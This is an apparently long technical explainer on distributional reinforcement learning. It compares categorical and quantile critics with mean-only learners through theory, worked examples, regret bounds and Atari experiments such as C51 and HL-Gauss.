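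When the two learners are equivalent, distributional learning can't give less variable estimates, though this is a popular explanation for its success. If we trained both learners with the same thousand random seeds, they would produce the same thousand estimates for every state and action, and so the same variance.

Better action choices also fail as an explanation, because agents with equal averages prefer the same action if they break ties the same way. They then take the same actions and collect the same experience, even with random exploration, provided they use the same random numbers. The result therefore extends from a fixed policy to agents that improve their policy as they learn. When the agents are equivalent, their preferred actions also change at the same times, so learning distributions doesn't reduce chattering, in which the preferred action keeps changing during training.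 The 2017 paper on C51 had suggested that it might.

None of this applies to an agent that uses more of the return distribution than its average, such as a risk-averse agent or one that explores actions whose predicted returns vary widely.

### Where the averages separate

A small change to the gradient can make a distributional learner's average differ from a mean-only learner's. This can happen when the distributional learner stores ordinary probabilities instead of cumulative ones and follows the gradient of the same squared Cramér distance. In Lyle and colleagues' counterexample, the grid is 0, 1 and 2, the prediction is one third for each value, and the target is one half each for 0 and 2. Both average 1, so a mean-only learner has no error and doesn't change its estimate. The gradient step, with step size α, lowers the middle probability by α/3 and leaves the other two alone. The probabilities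 then sum to less than 1, and the average falls to 1 − α/3.

Rescaling the probabilities would fix this example because the example is symmetric, but rescaling doesn't work in general. In the mixture example above, the same change of gradient turns the prediction of 0, 1 and 0 into −0.05, 0.75 and 0, with the step size that made the cumulative version equivalent. The average is then 3.75, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 raises it to about 5.36, while the correct value is 5.25.

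C51 uses a softmax to avoid negative probabilities, but this also means the theorem doesn't cover it. Rowland and colleagues distinguish its update, a single gradient step on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, from the mixture update. For example, suppose a table stores softmax scores for returns of 0, 5 and 10, with current probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and target probabilities of 0.7, 0 and 0.3. Both distributions average 3, so a mean-only learner doesn't change its estimate. With a step size of 1, C51's gradient changes the scores by +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1, which gives probabilities of about 0.63, 0.16 and 0.21 and an average of 2.89. The average falls because equal increases in score multiply the probabilities of 0 and 10 by the same factor, so 0, which was already more likely, gains more probability.

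If the target stayed fixed, further updates would bring the average back to 3, so in this case the softmax changes only the path the average takes to get there. The theorem doesn't establish whether that path is any better. In *Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, Kastner, Rowland and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier theory had replaced C51's loss with the Cramér distance to simplify the analysis. They prove that a modified version of the actual update, with a matrix that rescales the gradient, converges. They also conclude that, in practice, the learning rate should change with the number of grid values.

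The two learners' averages can also differ with a nonlinear network. Lyle and colleagues again prove this with an example, which uses a grid of −1, 0 and 1 and passes cumulative probabilities through an S-shaped function. The prediction and the target both average 0, but after one update the prediction averages about −0.05. Each output has its own feature, one twice as large as the other, and if the features were equal, the changes in the two outputs would cancel. The example is therefore better evidence that equivalence can fail than an explanation of why it fails in practice.

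In a deep network, the two learners can differ for a more general reason. The network learns its own features, and every output sends a gradient back to them. A distributional critic with the right average but the wrong distribution shape therefore keeps changing its features, which can alter the averages at other states, while a mean-only critic with the right average would leave them unchanged.

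The theorem does not cover quantile learners, even when they use a table. In the earlier example, a reward of 1 moved the mean-only estimate from 4 to 4.6 but left the average of the two quantiles at 4. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) describes quantile updates as highly non-linear even in a table. The average of the quantiles need not follow the mean-only update, and Rowland and colleagues found that it can sometimes be the more accurate estimate.

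### The experiments

Lyle and colleagues first tested the tabular results in a 12 by 12 gridworld, where an agent must reach a goal in as few steps as possible. They compared ordinary Q-learning with two categorical versions, one using gradients on cumulative probabilities and the other using gradients on the probabilities themselves. All the agents started with the same average predictions and used the same random seeds. The cumulative version performed identically to Q-learning, as the theorem predicts. The probability version did better on some seeds and worse on others. In a chain of three states, the probability version took poor routes more often as training went on, and its predicted probabilities included negative values and didn't add up to 1.

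The next experiments used two standard control tasks. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright, and in Acrobot it swings a two-part pendulum above a line. The learners were linear, with Fourier features, which are waves computed from the state variables. A higher order adds faster waves, which allow more detailed predictions. On CartPole, orders 1 to 4 give 15, 80, 255 and 624 features, respectively.

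The comparison included linear versions of DQN, C51 and S51. S51, from Bellemare, Le Roux and colleagues, is a categorical learner that drops the softmax and minimises the squared Cramér distance. With order 4 features, which are more than enough to represent the average return well, DQN learned faster than C51 and the cumulative version of S51. The version of S51 that takes gradients on probabilities did much worse. The differences were larger on Acrobot.

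According to the theorem, the cumulative version of S51 should have matched DQN, but it didn't. Lyle and colleagues attribute this to its initial weights, which didn't make the predicted probabilities add up to 1. That is plausible, and a run with corrected weights would test it. The step sizes could also explain the difference, because Lyle and colleagues chose the best one for each algorithm separately, whereas the theorem requires the same one for both.

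Reducing the number of features hurt the distributional learners more than it hurt DQN. DQN could perform both tasks with order 2 features, while the distributional learners did poorly with too few. We would expect the opposite if distributions helped a learner cope with a crude description of the state. A likely reason is that distributional learners have to use the same few features to fit the whole shape of the distribution as well as its average.

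The order changed when a two-layer neural network replaced the fixed features. C51 now generally did better than DQN, although both eventually reached the same score. S51 still struggled, and on Acrobot it scored far below C51. Lyle and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from better learning in the early layers of the network and from the softmax. The evidence for the softmax is less clear on Atari, where Bellemare, Le Roux and colleagues found that S51 scored higher than DQN on five games and matched C51 on three of them. The standard versions of CartPole and Acrobot also have deterministic dynamics, so these curves can't show whether the network's advantage grows with noise.

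### A checklist

1. List everything the agent uses to choose actions. If it uses the spread or the tails of the distribution, equivalence of the averages doesn't settle how it will behave.
2. Find out what the gradient acts on. Mixture updates in a table preserve the mean-only averages, and so do gradients on cumulative probabilities, in a table or with fixed linear features. Gradients on probabilities, softmax scores, quantiles and trained hidden layers can all change them.
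3. Compute the largest and smallest attainable returns and compare them with the ends of the grid. If the grid is too narrow, any difference may be a truncation error.
4. Give both learners the same starting averages and equivalent step sizes, and make sure that the predicted probabilities add up to 1.
5. Record a few thousand transitions, feed them to both learners in the same order, and log the largest gap between their averages after each update. If the gap never exceeds rounding error, use the mean-only learner unless something else needs the distribution. If a gap opens, the two can behave differently, and only a comparison of their returns can tell which is better.

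## Choose an estimator for noisy rewards and transitions

A quantile learner and a mean-only learner can estimate different average returns even when both store their estimates in a table. Testing them in a table helps show whether the quantile learner's averages are more accurate, because there is no network whose learned features could explain the result. Rowland and colleagues ran this test in 2023 and found that, if the environment is random enough, learning quantiles can often give a more accurate estimate of the average return than learning only the average.

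### Nine small problems

The policy was fixed, so the learners only had to predict. The nine problems combined three kinds of transition with three kinds of reward. In the first kind, the agent moved around a fixed cycle of 10 states. In the other two, it moved randomly among 20 states, to one of 6 possible successors in the second and to any state in the third. The rewards were fixed, had bell-curve noise, or had exponential noise, which is skewed and produces more large values. Both kinds of noise had a standard deviation of 1.

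One learner used ordinary temporal-difference updates, and the other learned 128 quantiles and averaged them. Both started from zero, used γ = 0.9, and made 1,000 updates, or 100 visits to each state of the cycle and about 50 to each state in the larger problems. Rowland and colleagues tried 40 constant learning rates for each learner, ran every setting 1,000 times, and measured the mean squared error against the true averages.

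With each learner at its best learning rate, the quantile learner was more accurate on all eight problems with any randomness. Two of these had fixed rewards, and only their transitions were random. Random transitions also make the bootstrapped target noisy. If a transition leads to a state worth 0 on one visit and a state worth 10 on another, the target changes by 9 at γ = 0.9, just as it would if the reward had changed by 9.

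On the ninth problem, where nothing was random, the mean-only learner was far better. It can use a learning rate of 1 because its targets contain no random noise. Each lap of the cycle then multiplies the largest error by 0.9 or less, so less than 0.003 percent of it remains after 100 laps. A quantile learner can't shrink its errors this way, because the size of its steps doesn't depend on the size of its errors.

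Rowland and colleagues varied the bell-curve noise on the cycle to find out how much it takes to reverse the ranking. The mean-only learner was far ahead when there was little noise, but the quantile learner gained steadily as the noise grew. The quantile learner had overtaken the mean-only learner by the time the standard deviation reached 1, roughly how much the average rewards differed between states. A task with slight reward noise and predictable transitions is therefore a poor candidate for quantile learning.

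Choosing the best of 40 learning rates requires knowing the true averages, which a practitioner doesn't know. But the results at other rates also favour quantiles, because rates that were too high harmed the quantile learner much less.

### Why quantile updates are less noisy

When a mean-only learner uses a constant learning rate α to estimate the average of a reward with variance σ², its estimate keeps fluctuating around the true average with variance ασ²/(2 − α). At α = 0.1, the fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.23 if σ is 1, and 2.3 if σ is 10. A lower rate reduces them but also slows learning. A quantile estimate moves by at most α per update, whatever the reward.

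The difference should be largest when extreme rewards are common, so Rowland and colleagues repeated the test with noise from a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has a finite mean but infinite variance. The quantile learner's error was much lower for all three kinds of transition. Part of this gap comes from measuring squared error. The mean-only estimate is a weighted sum of rewards with infinite variance, so its expected squared error is infinite at any learning rate, and a few extreme runs can dominate the measured average. Absolute error would have given those runs less weight.

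Bounded steps do not fully explain the full quantile learner's accuracy. Another learner with bounded steps was generally less accurate, and it did worse than the mean-only learner in several random environments. It used quantile updates but built its targets from the average prediction at the next state, so its quantiles described only the randomness of a single step. Clipping a mean-only learner's errors also bounds its steps, but the experiments did not include a clipped learner.

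The spread of the targets explains the rest. A full quantile learner compares each value with 128 targets, and if half of them lie below the current median, the median doesn't move. The one-step version has a single target, which lies either above or below the median, so the median moves by half the learning rate every time, even when it is already correct. Near convergence, the one-step version's updates often had several times the variance. This is direct evidence that predicting the distribution of the full return can make estimates of the average less noisy, at least in small tables with a fixed policy.

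### How many quantiles to use

The quantile learner's bias remains even with unlimited data. The mean-only learner has none in a table, so with enough data and a shrinking learning rate it eventually wins. If all rewards lie between Rmin and Rmax, Rowland and colleagues prove that the quantile learner's bias is at most

(Rmax − Rmin) / (2m(1 − γ)²),

where m is the number of quantiles. One factor of 1 − γ is there because returns can span a range of (Rmax − Rmin)/(1 − γ). Replacing the whole distribution with m values can shift its average by up to 1/(2m) of that range. The other factor appears because the learner bootstraps, so it repeats the approximation at every step and the errors accumulate.

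For rewards between 0 and 1 and 128 quantiles, the bound on bias is 0.39 at γ = 0.9 and 39 at γ = 0.99. Returns can reach 10 in the first case and 100 in the second, so the bound grows from about 4 percent of the range to 39 percent, which is too loose to be of much use. Guaranteeing a bias below 1 percent of the range would take 500 quantiles at γ = 0.9 and 5,000 at γ = 0.99. The bound is probably very pessimistic, since 16 quantiles did about as well as 128 in the experiments and beat the mean-only learner in every random environment. But those experiments all used γ = 0.9, and deep agents commonly use 0.99.

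The earlier example of a return that is 0 nine times out of ten shows how the bias depends on m. If the rare reward is 1 instead of 100, the true average is 0.1.

| Quantiles | Highest cumulative probability | Quantiles equal to 1 | Estimated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.917 | 1 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 16 | 0.969 | 2 | 0.125 |
| 128 | 0.996 | 13 | 0.102 |

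With four quantiles, the estimate misses the reward entirely, so an agent would prefer an action that always pays 0.05. More data wouldn't correct this. Ten quantiles give the exact answer because 0.1 is a multiple of one tenth, while six give an estimate that is too high. Adding quantiles reduces the largest possible error, but it can make a particular estimate worse.

A critic with m quantiles misses outcomes with a probability below 1/(2m), which is 0.39 percent for 128 quantiles. If a robot has a 1 in 500 chance of a crash that lowers its return by 1,000, the crash lowers its average return by 2, but a 128-quantile critic's estimate would not include it even after converging. Someone who knows roughly how rare the important events are can use this threshold to rule out values of m that are too small. If the required m is impractically large, a mean-only critic or a categorical critic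 with a wide enough grid is safer.

A small number of quantiles can also be enough. On the cycle with bell-curve noise, a single quantile, the median, was more accurate than 128 quantiles. The median equals the average on this problem, so there is no bias for extra quantiles to remove. But on several other random problems, the single quantile did worse than the mean-only learner.

### What extra data can and can't buy

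These experiments compare two update rules at constant learning rates, whereas statistical theory describes how much data any method needs. The theory usually assumes a simulator that can draw any number of next states from any state. To estimate every average return to within ε, a method needs on the order of 1/(ε²(1 − γ)³) draws per state. Halving the error takes four times as many draws, and going from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 takes about a thousand times as many. A simple mean-only method, which treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and solves for the averages, needs only this many draws, up to logarithmic factors.

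*Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* proves that a categorical method can learn the whole return distribution, to within ε in Wasserstein distance, from the same order of data as learning only the average return. The same holds with linear features, where *Accelerated Distributional Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses extra steps to reduce the variance of the updates.

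Results of this kind give no reason to learn a distribution in order to estimate averages. If a mean-only method matches the lower bound, no distributional method can improve on its worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The advantage that Rowland and colleagues measured must come from the particular problems and update rules they used.

Cheng and Zhang (2026) show in *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that increasing m to reduce the bias of quantile estimates often doesn't make them noisier. They build a model from n observations of each state and action, then compute the quantiles that the model implies. If the probability density of rewards stays above some positive minimum everywhere between 0 and 1, the sampling error falls as 1/√n, regardless of m. If the density falls steadily to zero at the ends of the range, the same holds for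 error measured by the simplest Wasserstein distance, which limits the error of the average.

But when a distance gives long moves more weight, by raising them to a power p above 2, the error can grow with the number of quantiles m, as m to the power 1/2 − 1/p. With p = 4, going from 16 quantiles to 256 can double the error. Cheng and Zhang construct a problem where growth at this rate is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors. So an agent that acts on averages can add quantiles without needing more data, while one that needs every extreme quantile to be accurate may need more. Their assumptions exclude rewards that take only a few values, such as the 0-or-1 reward above. Their estimator also solves a model instead of making small updates, so the result doesn't carry over directly to QR-DQN.

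### Regret and the size of the noise

Worst-case results don't show whether distributional learning does better on easier problems. Several papers answer this by bounding regret, the total a learner loses by not following the best policy from the start. They use costs instead of rewards, scaled so that an episode's total is between 0 and 1. If the best policy costs 0.2 and the learner's first three policies cost 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on average, its regret after three episodes is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.4.

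Ordinary bounds grow as √K, where K is the number of episodes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Being Distributional*, proved a first-order bound for a distributional learner, which replaces √K with √(K × V*) plus a smaller term. V* is the average cost of the best policy, so the bound improves when an almost cost-free policy exists. Wang, Oertell and colleagues (2024), in *More Benefits of Being Distributional*, then proved a second-order bound, which depends on variance. Leaving out logarithms and constants, it is

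regret ≤ H √(dβ × sum of Varₖ) + H^2.5 dβ.

Varₖ is the variance of the total cost under the policy used in episode k, and H is the number of steps in an episode. The other two quantities, d and β, measure the difficulty of the learning problem. Harder exploration increases d, and more candidate distributions increase β.

In the part of the bound that depends on noise, the square root of the summed variances over 10,000 episodes is 50 if each episode's cost has a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 if the standard deviation is 0.01, and 0 if nothing is random. A standard deviation of 0.5 is the largest possible for a cost between 0 and 1, and at that level the bound grows as √K, like the ordinary bound. These results therefore predict the largest gains when returns hardly vary, and they don't support the claim that distributional learning is better under heavy noise.

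#### Where the gain comes from

Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024), in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the gain with a simpler problem, in which each decision is separate and the learner sees the costs of all actions. One example shows how squared error goes wrong when some situations are noisier than others. Suppose the learner has 10,000 observations and two hypotheses, one true and one false. In the common situation, action A almost always costs 0, with an average of 1/80,000, and action B always costs 0.00125. The false hypothesis gives A an average of 0.0025 and so recommends B. In a rare situation, seen once in the data, A costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the false hypothesis gives it an average of 0. Now suppose that every observed cost of A is 0.

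| Total loss on action A | True hypothesis | False hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, common situation | 0.000002 | 0.062 |
| Squared error, rare situation | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy, common situation | 0.12 | 25 |
| Cross-entropy, rare situation | 0.69 | 0 |

Squared error selects the false hypothesis because one lucky draw in the noisy situation outweighs 9,999 small errors in the quiet one. The resulting policy has about 21 times the cost of the best one. Cross-entropy selects the true hypothesis by a wide margin. Both hypotheses consist of averages, so neither learner predicts a distribution. Changing the loss is enough to get a first-order bound.

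Cross-entropy on an average treats every cost as if it were a coin flip between 0 and 1. An average near 0 then implies little noise, but an average of 0.5 implies the maximum, even if the cost is 0.5 every time. A learner that fits whole distributions by maximum likelihood, meaning that it picks the candidate under which the observed costs were most probable, can find out that the cost never varies. Wang, Kallus and Sun make this precise with an inequality for two distributions p and q of costs between 0 and 1:

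difference between their averages ≤ 6σh + 8h².

Here σ is the standard deviation of p, and h is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. Maximum likelihood makes h² shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. The error in the average is therefore at most about σ/√n + 1/n, ignoring constants. When σ is 0, only the much smaller 1/n term remains. When σ is large, the first term dominates and the error shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate.

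They also give an example in which cross-entropy on averages fails to achieve a variance-dependent rate. The learner chooses between a sure cost of 0.5 and a coin flip whose average cost is higher by 1/(8√n). It considers only two hypotheses, the true one and one in which the two averages are equal. With probability at least one quarter, the false hypothesis fits the data better, and the learner may choose the coin. The example is weaker evidence for learning distributions than it appears, because maximum likelihood can make the same mistake. If its candidate distributions are coins with the two hypothesized averages, its loss is the same as cross-entropy's. The basic maximum-likelihood bound allows for this mistake because it includes the variance of the action the learner chooses.

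#### Assumptions and alternatives

The bounds for multi-step problems require distributional Bellman completeness, which means that applying the distributional Bellman update to any candidate the learner can represent must produce another candidate it can represent. Suppose a critic can represent only bell curves, and an action leads with equal chance to a state with returns near 0 or one with returns near 10. The correct updated distribution has two peaks, so the critic fails the condition. A mean-only critic needs to represent only the average, 5. Wang, Oertell and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is stronger than its mean-only counterpart, but argue that the practical success of distributional methods suggests it is often close enough to true.

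The algorithm behind the bounds also differs from C51 and QR-DQN in that it keeps every candidate that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and acts on the most optimistic of them. Finding that candidate is computationally intractable in general when episodes have several steps, so the experiments use one-step problems called contextual bandits, in which the agent sees a situation, chooses an action and gets its cost at once. The distributional version had a lower average cost than the squared-error version on all three tasks: 0.683 against 0.708 for house prices, 0.248 against 0.287 for insurance records, and 0.862 against 0.890 for images. However, there were only three runs per task, and the standard errors of 0.05 to 0.06 are larger than any of the differences.

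A learner can also get variance-dependent bounds without learning distributions. For tables and linear models, earlier methods mostly gave noisy observations less weight. *Second Order Bounds for Contextual Bandits with Function Approximation* (Pacchiano, 2024) extends these bounds to general sets of reward functions. Its method sorts observations by how uncertain the learner was about them, then fits average rewards by least squares, and doesn't require the variances in advance. If every reward has standard deviation σ, regret over T rounds grows as σ√T, apart from factors for the complexity of the functions. Pacchiano objects to the distributional approach because it has to assume the right family of noise distributions, in practice usually a simple one such as a bell curve or a coin flip. The proof covers only contextual bandits, but Pacchiano expects the technique to extend to multi-step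 problems.

The regret bounds give distributional learning its largest advantage when almost nothing is random, but that is where Rowland and colleagues found quantile learning far worse in the nine small problems. Both results can hold because the methods differ. A maximum-likelihood learner can become certain quickly when outcomes repeat, whereas a quantile learner with a constant learning rate takes steps of about the same size whether or not they repeat. The regret bounds therefore can't explain why quantile learning does well under noise. The evidence for that is the smaller variance of its updates.

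### When the recorded reward is wrong

If a sensor adds a random error with an average of 0 to every reward, the average returns stay the same, but the learned distribution becomes wider. An agent that acts on averages still has the right goal, though it may need more data.

Systematic errors, by contrast, can mislead both kinds of learner. Suppose action A always earns 1, but the sensor records 0 in 40 percent of cases, while action B earns 0.7 and is always recorded correctly. The recorded averages are 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, so a mean-only agent learns to choose B. A distributional critic learns that A returns 0 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.6. This matches the recorded data but doesn't show that the zeros are errors, so the distributional agent also chooses B.

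In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024) correct such errors by learning a distribution of immediate rewards. They divide the range of rewards into intervals and train a network to predict, from the state, action and next state, which interval the recorded reward will fall in. They assume that the most probable interval contains the true reward, and shift the recorded reward into it. For example, with intervals of width 1, a recorded reward of 5.2 is corrected to 3.2 if the most probable interval is 3 to 4. In the example with actions A and B, the most common recorded reward for A is 1, so the method would restore the right choice.

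They tested this on four simulated robots using PPO, a common training algorithm whose critic estimates only the mean return. Errors moved between 10 and 70 percent of rewards into other intervals. The method had the best score, or came within 5 percent of it, in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. A version that had to estimate the number of intervals and the range of rewards also did so in 44. The true interval can remain the most common even when 70 percent of rewards are wrong. For example, with six intervals and evenly spread errors, it gets 30 percent of the records and each of the others gets 14 percent.

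Under bell-curve noise with an average of zero, the gains were much smaller. The version that estimates the intervals scored 2 to 5 percent above plain PPO on three robots and slightly below it on the fourth. Noise seemed to help on one robot, Hopper, where plain PPO scored 2,123 with clean rewards and 2,699 with noisy ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the noise improved exploration. A higher score after adding noise therefore does not prove that a critic has learned to cope with it.

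This kind of correction assumes that the state, action and next state determine the true reward, so it would do harm in a task where rewards are truly random. If an action gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, the most probable reward is 0, and the method would treat the rewards of 100 as errors and remove them. The recorded rewards alone aren't enough to tell which case applies, because a faulty sensor and a truly random reward can produce the same numbers. Telling them apart requires a second source, such as a trusted measurement or a person checking a sample of recorded outcomes. If the average error in that sample is close to zero for every action and in every part of the task, the critic can be chosen on the grounds above. If it differs between actions, the rewards need correcting first.

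## Decide whether a deep network needs the distribution or only its loss

Distributional learning became popular because of its results with deep networks on Atari games, not its results in small tables. In 2017, C51 reached a median score of 178 percent of human performance, more than double DQN's. Averaged over three runs, C51 outscored a fully trained DQN on 45 of 57 games after only 50 million frames, a quarter of the full training time.

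The mean score is a poorer guide than the median because one game can distort it. Bellemare and colleagues first reported a mean of 1,010 percent for C51 over 57 games, then corrected it to 701 percent. The whole difference came from *Atlantis*. They had let its evaluation episodes run past the standard 30 minutes, which raised the score for that game from 5,199 to 22,824 percent.

Because plain Atari games are deterministic, "A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning" also tests C51 on an emulator that rejects the chosen action with probability 0.25 on each frame. On a scale set by random play and DQN, C51 improved on DQN by 126 percent on average but by only 21.5 percent in the median game, so a few games with very large gains must account for most of the average. C51 therefore still outperformed DQN with this randomness, but it is unclear whether the randomness increased its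 lead, because the paper gives no figure on the same scale for the deterministic games.

Some of the explanations Bellemare and colleagues offered require the distribution itself. One is that it gives the network steadier targets. If the same screen sometimes leads to a return of 0 and sometimes 10, the target for a mean-only critic keeps changing, while a distributional critic can represent both outcomes. The learned distribution may also average over the agent's recent policies as the policy changes. Another explanation is that a distribution gives the network more to predict, which may produce better features.

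Another possibility is that only the loss matters, because classification is easier for networks than regression. An early hint of this comes from the 2017 paper, in which Bellemare and colleagues tried a version with just two grid values, the ends of the range. The probability of the upper end then determines the average and carries no other information. With ends at −10 and 10, for example, a probability of 0.775 means an average of 5.5. This agent was in effect a mean-only learner with a classification loss, and it beat DQN in three of the five games used for tuning.

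### A histogram that carries only the average

Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, tested the loss on its own with a method called HL-Gauss. The network has the same outputs and the same cross-entropy loss as C51. The difference is in the target. HL-Gauss starts with the ordinary mean-only target, a single number y, and draws a bell curve around it with a fixed standard deviation σ. The target probability of each grid value z is the area of the bell curve that falls in its bin:

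p(z) = F(z + w/2) − F(z − w/2),

where w is the bin width and F is the bell curve's cumulative probability. The usual setting is σ = 0.75w, which spreads the target over about six grid values.

In the earlier transition, the reward is 1, γ = 0.9, and the next state returns 0 or 10 with equal chance. The grid is the whole numbers from 0 to 10. C51's target keeps the two possible returns, 1 and 10. HL-Gauss averages them to 5.5, then smooths that average over nearby grid values. The table also includes a simpler scheme called two-hot, which splits the probability between the two nearest grid values without smoothing.

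| Grid value | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C51 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two-hot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HL-Gauss | 0 | 0.004 | 0.087 | 0.409 | 0.409 | 0.087 | 0.004 | 0 |

All three targets average 5.5. The HL-Gauss target would be just as wide if the return were always exactly 5.5, because its width doesn't depend on how random the return is. Smoothing can distort the average near the ends of the grid, where part of the bell curve falls outside. A target of 10 on this grid would average about 9.6 after rescaling, so the grid needs to extend somewhat beyond the largest expected return.

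HL-Gauss can still learn some of the randomness in returns. If an action ends the episode with a reward of 0 or 10, the network sees some targets centred on 0 and others centred on 10, and the prediction with the lowest cross-entropy is a mixture of the two. But the target for the previous state uses only the average of that mixture, so it has a single peak. Farebrother and colleagues point out that two-hot is the same algorithm as one-step distributional learning, which keeps only the randomness of the next step. Comparing HL-Gauss with C51 therefore tests whether it helps to pass the whole distribution back from state to state.

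### What the loss accounts for

On 60 Atari games, passing the distribution back did not help. Farebrother and colleagues trained each agent for 200 million frames, with sticky actions and five runs per game, and compared the average of the middle half of the scores. HL-Gauss scored highest, followed by C51, and both beat DQN with squared error. HL-Gauss beat squared error in about three quarters of the games, and by at least 10 percent in half of them.

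HL-Gauss again beat C51, and both beat squared error, when the agents learned 17 games from a fixed set of recorded play instead of playing for themselves. During long training, the squared-error agent's scores fell, while those of HL-Gauss and C51 stayed roughly stable.

The other critics in these experiments help show which ingredient matters.

| Critic | Loss | Passed back to the previous state | Atari score compared with plain squared error |
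|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | Squared error | Average | No gain |
| Two-hot | Cross-entropy | Average | Lower |
| HL-Gauss | Cross-entropy, smoothed target | Average | Higher |
| C51 | Cross-entropy | Distribution | Higher, but below HL-Gauss |

Softmax outputs gave no gain when the loss was squared error, even though they keep the predicted values within the grid's range and limit the gradients, which might have been enough to stabilise training. So the softmax may be necessary, but it isn't sufficient. This goes against part of what Lyle and colleagues concluded from CartPole and Acrobot, that the softmax was responsible for some of C51's success.

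Cross-entropy isn't enough either, since two-hot used it and scored below squared error. Spreading the target over neighbouring grid values also seems to matter. It could help by discouraging the network from fitting each target too exactly, as similar smoothing does in image classifiers. To check this, Farebrother and colleagues varied the smoothing on 13 games, with grids of 21, 51, 101 and 201 values. A wide range of settings beat two-hot, and the best smoothing width σ, measured in units of return, was about the same for every grid. If smoothing only prevented overfitting to individual grid values, the best σ would probably depend on their spacing. Smoothing more likely helps because it lets the network learn something about returns of 5 and 6 from a target of 5.5.

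C51 and two-hot used a learning rate of 0.00025, four times DQN's, and a different optimiser setting. The higher rate can't fully explain C51's lead over DQN, because two-hot had the same rate and did worse than DQN. But the different settings make the size of the gap between classification and squared error less certain than the ranking of C51 and HL-Gauss.

The gap between HL-Gauss and squared error widens with larger networks. When Farebrother and colleagues trained one agent on 63 variants of the game *Asteroids*, performance with squared error got much worse as the network grew beyond a certain size, while performance with HL-Gauss improved slightly. They also trained a network with 80 million parameters on recorded play from 40 games. HL-Gauss scored about 45 percent higher than the best earlier result for that network, which came from C51, though each configuration had only one run.

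Someone whose agent acts on averages and already uses a large network can try HL-Gauss before C51. HL-Gauss needs the same number of outputs, and its target is simpler to compute. None of the experiments included QR-DQN or implicit quantiles, so they don't show how HL-Gauss compares with a quantile critic. Farebrother and colleagues say that their findings don't contradict the earlier theory on quantile learning, which concerns statistical benefits unrelated to cross-entropy.

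### Noise or changing targets

If the loss is what helps, it might do so by making the network less sensitive to noise. Farebrother and colleagues tested this by adding random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and η, to the rewards in recorded Atari play. They set η to 0.1, 0.3 or 1. As η increased, scores fell more slowly with HL-Gauss than with squared error.

This noise is never negative, so it raises the average reward as well as making rewards more variable. At η = 1 it adds an average of 0.5 to the reward at every step, which at γ = 0.99 raises the return of a long episode by about 50. It also favours longer episodes, which could change which policy is best. The test therefore mixes noise with a large shift in the returns, and noise centred on zero would have been easier to interpret. The comparison didn't include C51, so it provides no evidence about learning return distributions.

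Sticky actions make a cleaner test, and here C51 did take part.

| Atari setting | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Sticky actions on | HL-Gauss, then C51, then squared error |
| Sticky actions off | HL-Gauss and squared error about equal, C51 below both |

One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction for HL-Gauss, but the main results, from runs with sticky actions, agree with the table. C51 appears to have an advantage over a mean-only critic with squared error when games are random. But HL-Gauss also beats squared error in those games without passing back a distribution, and it doesn't fall behind when the games are deterministic.

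The lower ranking is hard to reconcile with the 2017 results, in which C51 far outscored DQN on deterministic games. The optimiser is one likely reason for the difference. Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN with Adam, which earlier research had found to narrow the gap between mean-only and distributional agents. At least part of C51's original lead may therefore have come from how DQN was trained.

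Besides being noisy, the targets change as the agent's policy improves. Farebrother and colleagues separated the two effects by training on the same recorded games with Q-learning and with SARSA. Q-learning builds each target from whichever next action currently has the highest predicted value, so the target changes whenever the preferred action does. SARSA uses the next action the recorded player took, so the critic evaluates a fixed policy. Most of HL-Gauss's advantage over squared error disappeared with SARSA.

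Any random events in the recorded games were the same for both methods, so HL-Gauss should have kept more of its advantage if it worked mainly by filtering out that randomness. The result suggests that much of the benefit comes from handling a changing policy. Sticky actions could also help HL-Gauss indirectly, for example by making the preferred action change more often, but the experiments didn't measure this.

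An artificial task that used images instead of games supports the same conclusion. The network had to predict a number for each image, and every 5,000 training steps the researchers drew a new set of numbers and increased them all by 8. Although this shouldn't make the task harder, the network trained with squared error became slower and slower to fit the new numbers, while those trained with HL-Gauss and two-hot reached about the same error each time. Returns often grow in a similar way as an agent improves.

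Training with cross-entropy also seems to give the network more useful features. After training agents on Atari, Farebrother and colleagues froze every layer except the last, which they retrained from scratch. The agents with features learned using HL-Gauss came closest to human performance. This supports the 2017 idea that a richer output improves the features, but the network didn't need to predict return distributions to learn them.

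### Chaotic environments

Chaos looks like a better argument for learning the distribution itself, because states that look the same to the agent can lead to very different returns. Rudd-Jones and colleagues cite a 2020 project by Marc Bellemare and others that used QR-DQN to steer stratospheric balloons. These balloons can only move up or down, so they steer by finding a height where the wind blows the right way. QR-DQN did better than mean-only methods, and the researchers attributed this partly to winds that produce several distinct clusters of returns. However, switching from a mean-only method to QR-DQN also changes the loss, so this result doesn't show whether the distribution or the loss mattered.

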